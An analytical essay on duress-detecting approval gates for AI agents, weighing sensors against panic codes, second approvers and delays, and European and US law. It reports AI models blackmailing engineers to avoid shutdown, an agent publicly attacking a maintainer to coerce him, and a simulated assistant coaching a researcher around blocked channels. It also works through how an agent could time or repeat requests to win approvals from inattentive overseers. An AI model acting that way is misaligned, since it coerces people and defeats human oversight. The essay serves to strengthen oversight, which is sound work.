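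The premise about calm bodies has the least direct support, because none of the studies of approvals described below recorded signals from anyone's heart or skin. It is still plausible, because a person who hasn't noticed a danger has no reason to fear it, and Anthropic's experiment on approval prompts shows that people very often approve dangerous actions without noticing the danger. How often a sensor would react depends on whether the agent threatens the approver, persuades her, or catches her at a careless moment.

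### Threats

A sensor is most likely to detect duress when the agent makes a threat, because the approver knows about the threat and is probably frightened. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* describes a 2025 study in which the company put AI models from many developers into fictional ethical dilemmas. In one scenario, models blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. Claude Opus 4, then one of Anthropic's most capable models, did so up to 96 per cent of the time. Every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has completed the same test without blackmailing anyone.

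That is real progress, but a perfect score on one test is limited evidence about other situations. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) report in *Teaching Claude Why* that training a model on scenarios closely resembling the test reduced its misbehaviour there without improving its results on separate audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had some of this training, had a blackmail rate near zero but misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5 in unfamiliar situations. Training a model to advise people facing ethical dilemmas generalised better.

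A model may also behave well because it recognises a test. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, mention an experiment in which suppressing Sonnet 4.5's internal representations of being evaluated raised its blackmail rate from zero to about 7 per cent. An approver may therefore face a somewhat higher risk than the test score implies, though the scenario was fictional and Anthropic has since replaced the model.

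In one incident outside the laboratory, a volunteer who maintains matplotlib, a software library for drawing graphs, rejected a code change from an autonomous agent known as MJ Rathbun. The agent then published a personal attack on him, which Lynch and colleagues describe as an attempt to coerce him into reversing his decision. He was in effect an approval gate, since the agent's code could not enter the library without his agreement.

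An agent can also help a person make a threat. In one of the simulations by Lynch and colleagues, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro found a confidential personnel file for a user who wanted to blackmail a fellow board member over a vote. A gate's designer should count a threat as duress even when no person is behind it, because an approver who gives in to a threat from software is just as frightened and her approval is just as bad.

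Whether a sensor would catch such a threat depends on how soon the request follows it. A published attack or a threatening email might arrive days before the agent makes its request, and by then the approver's fear could have faded, as it could during a long blackmail. But an agent has to make its threat in words, and it usually sends them through a channel the employer can record. A security officer who reads the message learns who is threatening whom and over what, which skin conductance can't show.

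### Persuasion

A duress detector should not flag persuasion, but an agent could use persuasion to get something done that it is not permitted to do itself.

Lynch and colleagues describe a simulation in which this happened. Claude Opus 4.5 played Atlas, an assistant at a fictional version of Anthropic, and discovered that the company was about to publish a misleading safety result. Atlas first complained internally, as it should have. Leadership told it to drop the matter, and after the product launched, the software blocked its emails to outside auditors. Atlas then turned to Jenny, a junior researcher. It gave her evidence she would not have found alone, repeatedly told her what was at stake, and said a question from her would "fit naturally" into a discussion with researchers at other companies. When she asked for help with the wording, Atlas drafted the question, and she posted it.

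Atlas warned Jenny that she could lose her job and said it would not ask her to sacrifice her career, but it did not threaten her. She was still frightened, so a wrist sensor might have set off an alarm, but her fear was of what her employer might do. Another AI model played Jenny, so there were no physiological signals to measure. The researchers had also searched for failures of this kind and could not reliably count them, so the case shows that such coaching can happen but not how often. If an agent convinced an approver that a deletion was routine, the approver would have much less to fear than Jenny did.

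Several features of current AI systems could make an approver overconfident. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) reviews research in which people took a chatbot's fluent style, or the mere presence of citations, as a sign of accuracy. Experienced developers assumed that an agent would do what its plan said. Users also preferred and trusted models that flattered them. These effects would tend to reassure an approver, who would then probably look calm.

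A sensor could not correct for this, because good explanations reassure people too. If the agent truthfully tells the engineer that a second copy of the backups exists, she should relax and approve, but she may relax just as much if the claim is false. Her body responds to what she believes, so someone has to check whether the second copy exists.

None of these studies measured how often an agent can persuade an approver to make a bad decision, or what happens to the approver's pulse when it does. Lynch's simulation had no human participants, and the research on trust deals more with answers and plans than with approvals.

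### Asking at the right moment

Researchers have better data on people who approve one request after another. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,053 paid testers who used Claude Code, the company's programming agent. Once in each session, the researchers replaced the text of a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6 per cent) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts.

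Anthropic ran this experiment to justify a product that replaces most prompts with an automatic check, so it had an interest in the result. The testers worked in a test environment and had nothing of their own to lose, which may have made them careless. Those who had already answered 50 prompts may have been the ones who always clicked fastest, which could also explain the decline over a session. Still, the main finding is hard to dismiss. Even fresh testers approved about five in six of the dangerous commands, and real users of Claude Code approve 97 per cent of prompts, though most of those are presumably harmless.

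#### The parole judges

Tiredness is the usual explanation for such a decline, and the best-known evidence for it comes from courts. In *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (2011), Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso analysed 1,112 rulings by eight Israeli judges, most of them on parole requests. The judges granted about 65 per cent of requests at the start of the day and just after each meal break, but almost none by the end of each session. The researchers concluded that deciding case after case wears judges down, so they choose the easier option of leaving the prisoner's situation unchanged.

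*Quantifying the cost of decision fatigue* makes two criticisms. The first is that judges may have arranged the cases by difficulty. The second is that the pattern may come partly from the length of the cases, since favourable rulings took 7.4 minutes on average and unfavourable ones 5.2. If a judge avoids starting a long case just before lunch, the last cases of the morning will mostly be short, and short cases more often end in refusal. A simulation showed that this could inflate the apparent effect of fatigue. Danziger and colleagues reply that the order depended mainly on when the prisoners' lawyers arrived, and that judges did not know the details of the next case. This is a fair answer to the first criticism and makes the second less likely, though a judge might still guess which cases would be long.

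A much larger study, *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare* (Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues, 2025), found no effect. It covered 231,076 calls to a Swedish medical advice line, where nurses rate how urgently each caller needs care. The researchers fixed their hypotheses and analysis before they had access to the data. In the early afternoon, nurses near the end of the morning shift, who had worked for 6.5 hours on average, took calls from the same queue as nurses who had just started. The nurses near the end of their shift were no more likely to fall back on their own most common rating or to rate cases as more urgent to be safe, the two effects expected from fatigue. Comparing calls before and after breaks gave the same result. In every main test, the data were more than 22 times as probable if fatigue had no effect as if it had the predicted one.

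#### Habit and the easier answer

The nurses' results make it doubtful that an agent could gain much simply by waiting until an approver is tired. They are weaker evidence about permission prompts, because each caller had a different problem and needed several minutes of attention, while a prompt takes a second and the right answer has nearly always been yes. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described repeated approval that may reflect habit or pressure to keep working as well as fatigue. Habit is a better explanation than exhaustion for testers who approved most of the dangerous commands even at the start.

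In the parole study, tired judges refused more often because refusing took less work, so fatigue could make an overseer more likely to refuse or to approve, depending on which is easier. If requests lapse when nobody answers, a tired approver might let one lapse, which is safe. In a programming tool, approving takes one click and refusing interrupts the job, so a tired approver is more likely to approve. An agent would gain more by making approval the easier answer than by timing its requests for when the approver is tired.

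LICET's distance test might even refuse careful approvers more often than bored ones, because someone who clicks through prompts out of boredom is probably closer to her resting baseline than someone who has stopped to worry about an irreversible deletion. The gate might also stop a hurried approver, since rushing tends to raise arousal. That would be a good result, though for the wrong reason. Both predictions would be easy to test with volunteers and planted requests.

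### Would noisy readings help the agent?

Neubauer and colleagues want machines to predict people's decisions from bodily and behavioural signals, a field they call relatively new. A machine could then, for example, take over some tasks when a soldier is overloaded. An AI agent could use the same predictions to ask for approval when the approver is least likely to check.

Since these signals are too noisy to identify duress, it is natural to hope that they are too noisy to exploit. But the agent has an easier problem than the detector, because inattention is common and duress is rare. Suppose an approver is inattentive 30 per cent of the time, and a sensor picks out those moments as well as the Fitbit software picked out stressful minutes in daily life, with a sensitivity of 47 per cent and a false alarm rate of 9 per cent. When the sensor indicates inattention, the probability that she really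 is inattentive is

(0.3 × 0.47) / (0.3 × 0.47 + 0.7 × 0.09) = 0.69

With the same error rates and duress in 1 approval out of 1,000, only about 1 alarm in 200 was real. Mistakes also matter less for the agent, because a wrong guess usually just leads to a refusal, while a detector's error either stops legitimate work or misses an overseer under duress.

The table gives the chance that the approver accepts a bad request, depending on what the agent can tell about her attention. The lax approver accepts 95 per cent of bad requests when she is inattentive and 83 per cent when she is attentive, which match the late and early results, respectively, of Anthropic's experiment. The conscientious approver accepts 90 and 40 per cent, but these figures are invented.

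| | Agent asks at random | Agent waits for the noisy signal | Agent always knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lax approver | 87% | 91% | 95% |
| Conscientious approver | 55% | 75% | 90% |

An agent gains little from seeing an approver's physiological readings if that person accepts nearly everything anyway. It gains far more when the approver usually checks requests, so leaked readings would do the most damage to the best-run approval processes.

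Asking again could be more effective than good timing. If the lax approver's answers were independent, there would be a 98 per cent chance that she approved at least one of two requests made at random moments. But a person who has just rejected something alarming would probably be more wary the second time.

These figures are only arithmetic, since none of these studies gave an agent a person's readings and measured whether it obtained more approvals. The Fitbit software detects stress, and an inattentive approver may have no clear physiological pattern. An agent also has information that may be more useful than a pulse, such as the time of day, the number of requests it has already sent and how many seconds the approver spent on each. Ten consecutive answers in under a second each would suggest inattention without any heart-rate data.

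An agent could learn to time or induce approvals without planning to. Mitchell and colleagues warn of a feedback loop in which training reinforces the effects of poor oversight. If a developer rewards an agent whenever people approve its requests, training will favour whatever timing and wording gets approvals, including from people who have stopped reading. Outsiders might also induce approvals deliberately. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* cites work at Google DeepMind that anticipates attacks designed to cause approval fatigue.

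### Keeping the approver's state from the agent

LICET's response format makes exploitation easier than necessary. It gives the agent the coercion rating, the reason for any refusal, and whether the server classed the approver as cognitively "normal" or "impaired". The agent doesn't receive her pulse or skin readings and can't calculate them from the codes without the server's secret key, but it can still learn from the categories. STATE_ANOMALY suggests trying later, and PHARMACOLOGICAL_ANOMALY indicates that she may be taking medicine. The draft also lists a web address for the history of past authorisations without specifying who may use it. Each log entry includes the time, outcome, coercion rating and cognitive state, so an agent with access could find the hours when she usually passes.

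Pereira already keeps raw readings out of the log and away from auditors. The agent shouldn't see them either, since it needs only a token or the answer "not approved". The server can send the reason for a refusal to the approver and a security officer, who can fix a loose sensor or ask what is wrong. A refusal should look the same and take the same time to arrive whether it came from the sensor or the approver, so that the agent can't tell which one it has to get past.

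Even if refusals came without reasons, an agent could learn over hundreds of requests when approval is most likely, so somebody else should control the schedule. A separate queue could hold the agent's requests and release them at times the approver has chosen, with a limit on the number per session. Urgent requests, such as a change to a patient's medication, would need a faster route. A person or a fixed rule should decide what qualifies, because an agent that could declare an emergency could also use it to hurry the approver. Scheduling would help only modestly, though. If Anthropic's figures applied, it would keep approvers in the range where they still let through 83 per cent of dangerous commands.

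Limiting repeats is probably more valuable, but the limit has to cover what an action does, not just how the agent words it. One practitioner in *Let the Agent Do It?* refused several requests, but the agent continued by another approach, and the practitioner could not tell whether it still respected the boundary. Claude Code's automatic mode already has a similar rule and returns to asking the user after three blocked actions in a row or twenty in a session. For an irreversible action, a designer could allow one attempt and require a person to reopen the request. LICET as it stands could not adopt that limit, because it would wrongly refuse more than a quarter of calm approvers, and somebody would have to reopen each of those requests.

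None of these measures prevents an agent from describing an action misleadingly. Software outside the agent's control should therefore work out what the action would do, such as which files it would delete and whether anyone could recover them, and show this to the approver. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) uses prompts that describe the action without recommending approval. It also studies rules that people write in advance, at a time the agent does not choose, although these may not suit later situations. Mitchell and colleagues propose rotating overseers, training them to recognise their own fatigue, and adding friction at important points.

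Friction may work best when there are few decisions and each one matters. Users of Claude Code reject 39 per cent of the plans it presents but only 3 per cent of individual permission prompts. Users probably made many of those plan rejections because they preferred a different plan, not because they spotted a danger, but the rejections show that people were reading. In Anthropic's experiment, an automatic check that examined the commands themselves blocked 89 per cent of the dangerous ones, but the company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

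## What a weak duress signal can be used for, and the alternatives

An inaccurate test can still be useful if enough people believe in it. The National Research Council thought polygraph screening probably deters some wrongdoing and draws admissions for this reason. Security officials at several US agencies told the Council that the polygraph exposed far more disqualifying behaviour than background checks did. The Council could not tell whether this was due to the test's accuracy or to people's belief in it, and found very little research on what makes such a test a deterrent.

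This benefit carries over poorly to an approval gate. A polygraph deters the spy who would have to take it, but at a gate the hospital engineer wears the sensor, and it would deter the men coercing her only if they knew about it, believed it worked and saw no way around it. Admissions may carry over better, since a blackmailed approver who thinks her watch will reveal the duress might go to the security office first. But her employer could probably get much of that benefit by having someone ask her privately every few months whether anyone is pressuring her.

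The Council also expected deterrence to be considerably weaker if everybody knew that nobody failed the test. A manufacturer that raises its alarm threshold to please customers would therefore weaken the deterrent too, once people found out.

### A key that fails under threat

Gupta and Gao hope for a stronger deterrent from their skin conductance key, which a frightened owner shouldn't be able to produce. They suggest such keys for bank vaults, airliner cockpit doors and people who hold secrets in wartime. Vault keys would apply to few bank robberies, since only 58 of the 1,094 US robberies they cite for the third quarter of 2009 involved a vault or safe. On a cockpit door, the key would also keep out a terrified flight attendant trying to get in after both pilots collapsed.

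The key can deter only attackers who know that it fails under coercion. Gupta and Gao assume that all attackers know this. They acknowledge that the owner could otherwise be in danger, but leave that problem aside. The key must also fail nearly every time its owner is coerced. Suppose criminals stand to gain $2.4 million, about the average in CertiK's cases, and a gate stops 47 per cent of coerced approvals, the share of stressful minutes that the Fitbit software caught. Their expected gain falls to about $1.3 million. The gate then deters only criminals who would accept the burdens of the attack, including the risk of prison, for $2.4 million but not for $1.3 million.

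An unreliable gate may be worse for the victim than no gate. Hurting her would be pointless if fear made the key fail every time, but if it fails only most of the time, her captors have a reason to hold her family longer, make her try again or force a sedative on her. They may also decide that she is failing on purpose. Gupta and Gao note that, with the voice half of their key, an attacker could accuse the owner of deliberately saying the wrong password. With a skin sensor, she could not prove that she was cooperating.

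### Block, delay or bring in someone else

How much danger an alarm creates for the approver depends on what the organisation does next.

| Response | If the alarm is false | If the approver is under duress |
|---|---|---|
| Block the action | Legitimate work stops, and the approver may have to explain her health or mood | The action stops, but her captors find out at once and may punish her |
| Delay the action | The action happens late, which could harm a patient waiting for a new dose | Rescuers gain time, but her captors may hold her family until the delay ends |
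| Quietly bring in a colleague | The colleague loses time and may learn something private about her | Her captors notice nothing if the screen looks normal, but the colleague may let the action through |

Since most alarms will be false, quietly bringing in a colleague is usually the best of these options. It also fits the Council's advice that a failed polygraph test should only prompt further investigation. The colleague should start by finding out whether anyone needs these backups erased tonight, not by phoning the engineer, who will say she is fine. The colleague can check whether the erasure is needed without knowing whether someone is coercing her.

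The response to an alarm stays hidden from the captors only if they see the same thing with and without one. A delay that occurs only after an alarm would reveal it. The gate should therefore hold every deletion for the same length of time, say an hour, and the alarm should change only who looks at the request during that hour. This also hides the approver's state from the AI agent.

A weak signal helps most when reviewers can't look at everything. Suppose that 10 of 10,000 approvals are coerced and a team has time to review 100. If it picks them at random, it will review about 1 per cent of the coerced ones. If it picks only from approvals that set off a detector with the Fitbit software's error rates, it will review about 5 per cent. About 95 per cent of the coerced approvals would still go unreviewed, and the employer would have to monitor everyone's body. The Council found no study that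 measured how much the polygraph adds to the other evidence an agency already has. A buyer should ask the maker of a duress gate for a measurement of how much the gate adds to the buyer's existing evidence.

### Panic codes

A panic code lets the approver raise the alarm herself. *Panic Passwords* (Clark and Hengartner, 2008) analyses the version used in burglar alarms, which has one code for normal use and another that looks equally valid but silently calls for help. At an approval gate, an engineer being forced to approve the deletion of backups would enter the second code. The screen would confirm the deletion, but the server would keep the backups and alert security.

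A duress code that an approver enters deliberately can be far more specific than her pulse. Suppose, using invented figures, that half of threatened approvers would use the code and that people enter it by mistake in 1 of every 100,000 uncoerced approvals. An alarm then multiplies the odds of duress by 50,000, compared with 44 for Gupta and Gao's best result. If 1 approval in 100,000 is coerced, there will be about two false alarms for each real one, instead of nearly 2,300. The mistake rate depends on the code. Clark and Hengartner's example swaps the last two digits of the normal PIN, which is easy to remember but also a common typing error.

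Clark and Hengartner assume an attacker who knows how the system works, watches the victim type and can make her do it again. He can defeat the two-code system by having her approve the deletion twice with different codes, because one of them must be the real one. The other code sets off the silent alarm, so this works well only for an attacker who doesn't need to avoid the alarm, such as one who expects to be gone before the police arrive.

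They suggest locking the account whenever someone enters two different codes within a set period, in either order. An attacker then can't tell from the lock which code was real, unless he knows that the user entered her real code recently. An engineer who approves 20 actions a day has nearly always done so, so if her panic code triggers the lock, the attacker will know she entered it. She would need a separate pair of codes for irreversible actions, but she might forget them because she would rarely use them.

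The attacker can also make her write down the real code and the panic code, and then he can pick one at random. He will get the real one half the time. With four panic codes, his chance falls to one in five, but she has more to remember.

A lock does little against someone who can keep up the pressure for months, such as an employer or a violent partner. For these cases, Clark and Hengartner propose a password of five dictionary words. Any other five dictionary words count as a panic signal, so the user can invent as many panic passwords as the attacker demands. The system treats any entry containing a non-word as an error, which should catch many typing mistakes. A standard dictionary of about 25,000 words gives roughly 25,000⁵ combinations (73 bits), too many for an attacker to guess.

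Panic codes also require the server to fake a convincing response. A server can easily hide backups and report that it has erased them, but it can't fake a cryptocurrency transfer to people who are watching for the money to arrive. Clark and Hengartner leave the general problem of fake responses unsolved, and they assume an honest server. They also warn that an attacker could force the victim to reset her codes, so for serious uses they want people to set and reset codes in person, somewhere safe.

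We don't know whether frightened people would use these codes. Clark and Hengartner called for user studies. *The Password You Hope You Never Use* (2025) surveyed 281 people about where duress passwords would be useful, and they favoured critical institutions and personal accounts such as banking. Their opinions don't show that they would remember the code, or dare to enter it, at gunpoint. An employer could at least test memory safely by asking approvers, without warning, to enter their panic code six months after they chose it.

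A blackmailed approver who wants to protect her secret may choose not to use the code. In principle a sensor has the advantage because it doesn't need her cooperation, but her bodily response is likely to be weakest under prolonged blackmail.

### A second approver, a delay, or no authority at all

Two-person approval works only if the attackers can't reach or fool both people and the second person checks the request independently. The men in the engineer's house could find out in advance who her usual co-approver is and send someone to his house too. If the server picks the second approver at random from ten people after the request arrives, they would have to prepare for all ten.

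The independent check is harder to achieve. A second approver as careless as the fresh testers in Anthropic's experiment would stop only about one in six coerced approvals. The second approver is also likely to trust a request that a competent colleague has already approved, so the system should show the action before the colleague's decision. No published experiment seems to have measured how often a second approver stops a coerced approval, but an employer could estimate this by planting harmless fake requests that appear to come from a trusted colleague.

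A mandatory delay works only if the attackers can't hold out until it ends and somebody who is free to act notices the pending action. Toscano had more than a day to go to the police and didn't, so a delay would not have helped him if only he could cancel the action. The server should therefore notify several people, any of whom can stop the action. A delay would suit the erasure of backups, which can usually wait three days, but not an urgent change to a patient's medication.

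The most direct protection is to take the authority away from anyone attackers can easily reach. The hospital group could allow permanent deletions only from a guarded office, or give the final decision to a team in another city. Some shops similarly use a time-delay safe and post a notice that staff can't open it. Like Gupta and Gao's key, this deters only attackers who know about it. But the engineer would be unable to help them, however her skin reacted that night, and she could easily explain why. Attackers may then go after the people who do hold the authority, so those people need better protection than she has at home.

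### Keys that the owner doesn't know

Researchers have also tried to create passwords that users can't be forced to reveal because they don't consciously know them. In 2012, Bojinov and colleagues used a computer game to train volunteers on a hidden sequence of moves. The volunteers later performed well enough on the sequence to identify themselves, but could not reconstruct it or even recognise short pieces of it.

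This protects against an attacker who wants to take the key and use it elsewhere. The men in the engineer's house only need her to use it once, which she can do by playing the game at her own table while they watch. If fear spoiled her performance, the key would work like Gupta and Gao's, and ordinary stress would cause the same problem. In *Using procedural memory to thwart "rubber-hose cryptanalysis"*, an online discussion of the idea, one commenter doubted that any system could reliably separate duress from general stress in everyone, and another joked that people with flu would lose access to their email. A third considered distress passwords simpler and more reliable, which is true for an approval gate.

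### The European ban on inferring emotions at work

The EU AI Act, whose oversight requirement LICET is meant to meet, probably forbids such a gate in most workplaces. Since February 2025, it has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. The amendments that took effect in July 2026 left the ban in place, according to the law firm Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026).

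The European Commission reads the ban broadly in its *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* (2025), which are not binding on courts. It treats heartbeats and electrocardiograms as biometric data, and it counts any physical or virtual space where people do their jobs as a workplace. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* reports that the Dutch data protection authority includes working from home, so the engineer's kitchen would count. The Commission's list of emotions is open-ended, and its examples of banned uses include detecting "emotional arousal and anxiousness" in students during an online exam.

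In its defence, a manufacturer could argue that a fixed formula like LICET's distance test is not an AI system, though that would be harder to argue for software trained on recordings of stressed people. It could also argue that duress is a situation, not an emotion. That is true, but the gate can detect duress only through fear or general arousal, and the Commission rejects attempts to avoid the ban by relabelling an emotion as an attitude.

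The wording of the Act leaves room for two more arguments against applying the ban. The Future of Privacy Forum points out that the ban mentions emotions but not intentions, and Pereira claims to verify intent. The Dutch authority, however, reads the ban as covering both. The Forum also notes a dispute over whether biometric data must be capable of identifying someone, as EU data protection law requires. If it must, many emotion detectors would fall outside the ban, but this argument would be hard to make for LICET, which uses the approver's heartbeat to identify her.

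#### Would the safety exception apply?

The European Commission limits "safety" to the protection of life and health, and expressly excludes protecting property against theft or fraud. It also does not allow general monitoring of stress at work. It accepts measuring anxiety only where stress would create a specific danger, such as when an employee operates dangerous machines or handles dangerous chemicals.

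A duress gate for bank transfers would therefore almost certainly fall outside the exception. The case for a gate on medication doses or a power grid is stronger, because a coerced approval could kill someone. A gate on the hospital's backups falls in between, since losing medical records can harm patients. But the employer must also ask whether a less intrusive measure would achieve the same purpose, and a three-day delay with several people able to cancel probably would. A court would be unlikely to accept continuous monitoring of the engineer's heart before the hospital had tried that delay.

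The ban does not cover checks for physical states such as pain and fatigue. An employer could use a system that only detects whether an approver is falling asleep, as carmakers do for drivers. LICET's blood oxygen check is probably outside the ban too. The Future of Privacy Forum calls the line between emotion and fatigue thin, and heart rate variability responds to both, so whether the ban applies may depend on the purpose of the measurement.

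#### Duties for a gate that escapes the ban

A gate that qualified for the exception would still be a high-risk system. A gate that a private person used at home to protect their own cryptocurrency would also be high-risk, although the workplace ban would not apply. The Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) give the example of a high-risk smartwatch that infers its owner's mood from heart rate, even if only the owner sees the result. The draft lists limited reliability, lack of specificity and limited generalisability as the main weaknesses of emotion recognition, and duress detectors have all three.

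The Act's detailed duties for high-risk systems now begin on 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned, but Cooley notes that its transparency rules for new systems have applied since August 2026. These rules include a duty to tell people when a system is reading their emotions. An employer that relied on the safety exception could not reuse the data for another purpose, such as judging the approver's performance. LICET's permanent log of coercion ratings would make that limit hard to enforce.

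Breaking the AI Act's ban on inferring emotions at work carries the same maximum fine as breaking the Act's newest prohibition, which Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, gives as €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Data protection law applies separately. In 2022, before the AI Act existed, Hungary's regulator found that Budapest Bank had broken data protection rules by analysing emotions in the voices of customers and staff, and ordered it to stop.

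### Limits in the United States

The United States has no general ban on inferring emotions at work. The closest federal law is the Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988, which bars most private employers from requiring or requesting lie detector tests or punishing workers who refuse. It exempts government employers and makes narrow exceptions for some security firms, drug companies and investigations of specific losses.

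The law covers devices that employers use to form an opinion about a person's honesty. It probably doesn't cover a gate that only measures how far an approver's readings are from her baseline. Adding polygraph-style questions could change that, because the software would then use her skin response to assess whether her answers are honest. A private employer that did this would be taking a serious legal risk.

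The Americans with Disabilities Act may be the larger obstacle. It allows employers to require medical examinations of current staff only when they are job-related and consistent with business necessity. Monitoring staff with a device that records an electrocardiogram, flags heart medicines and logs low blood oxygen could well count as a medical examination. The employer would then have to justify the monitoring for the particular job, which would be harder because panic codes and second approvers are available.

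American courts have also been sceptical of polygraph evidence. In *United States v. Scheffer* (1998), the Supreme Court upheld a military rule that excluded all polygraph results, because scientists disagreed about whether the test was valid. If prosecutors used a log entry with a "LOW" coercion risk to argue that the engineer had acted freely, her lawyer could raise the same objection, and far less research supports the coercion rating than supports the polygraph.
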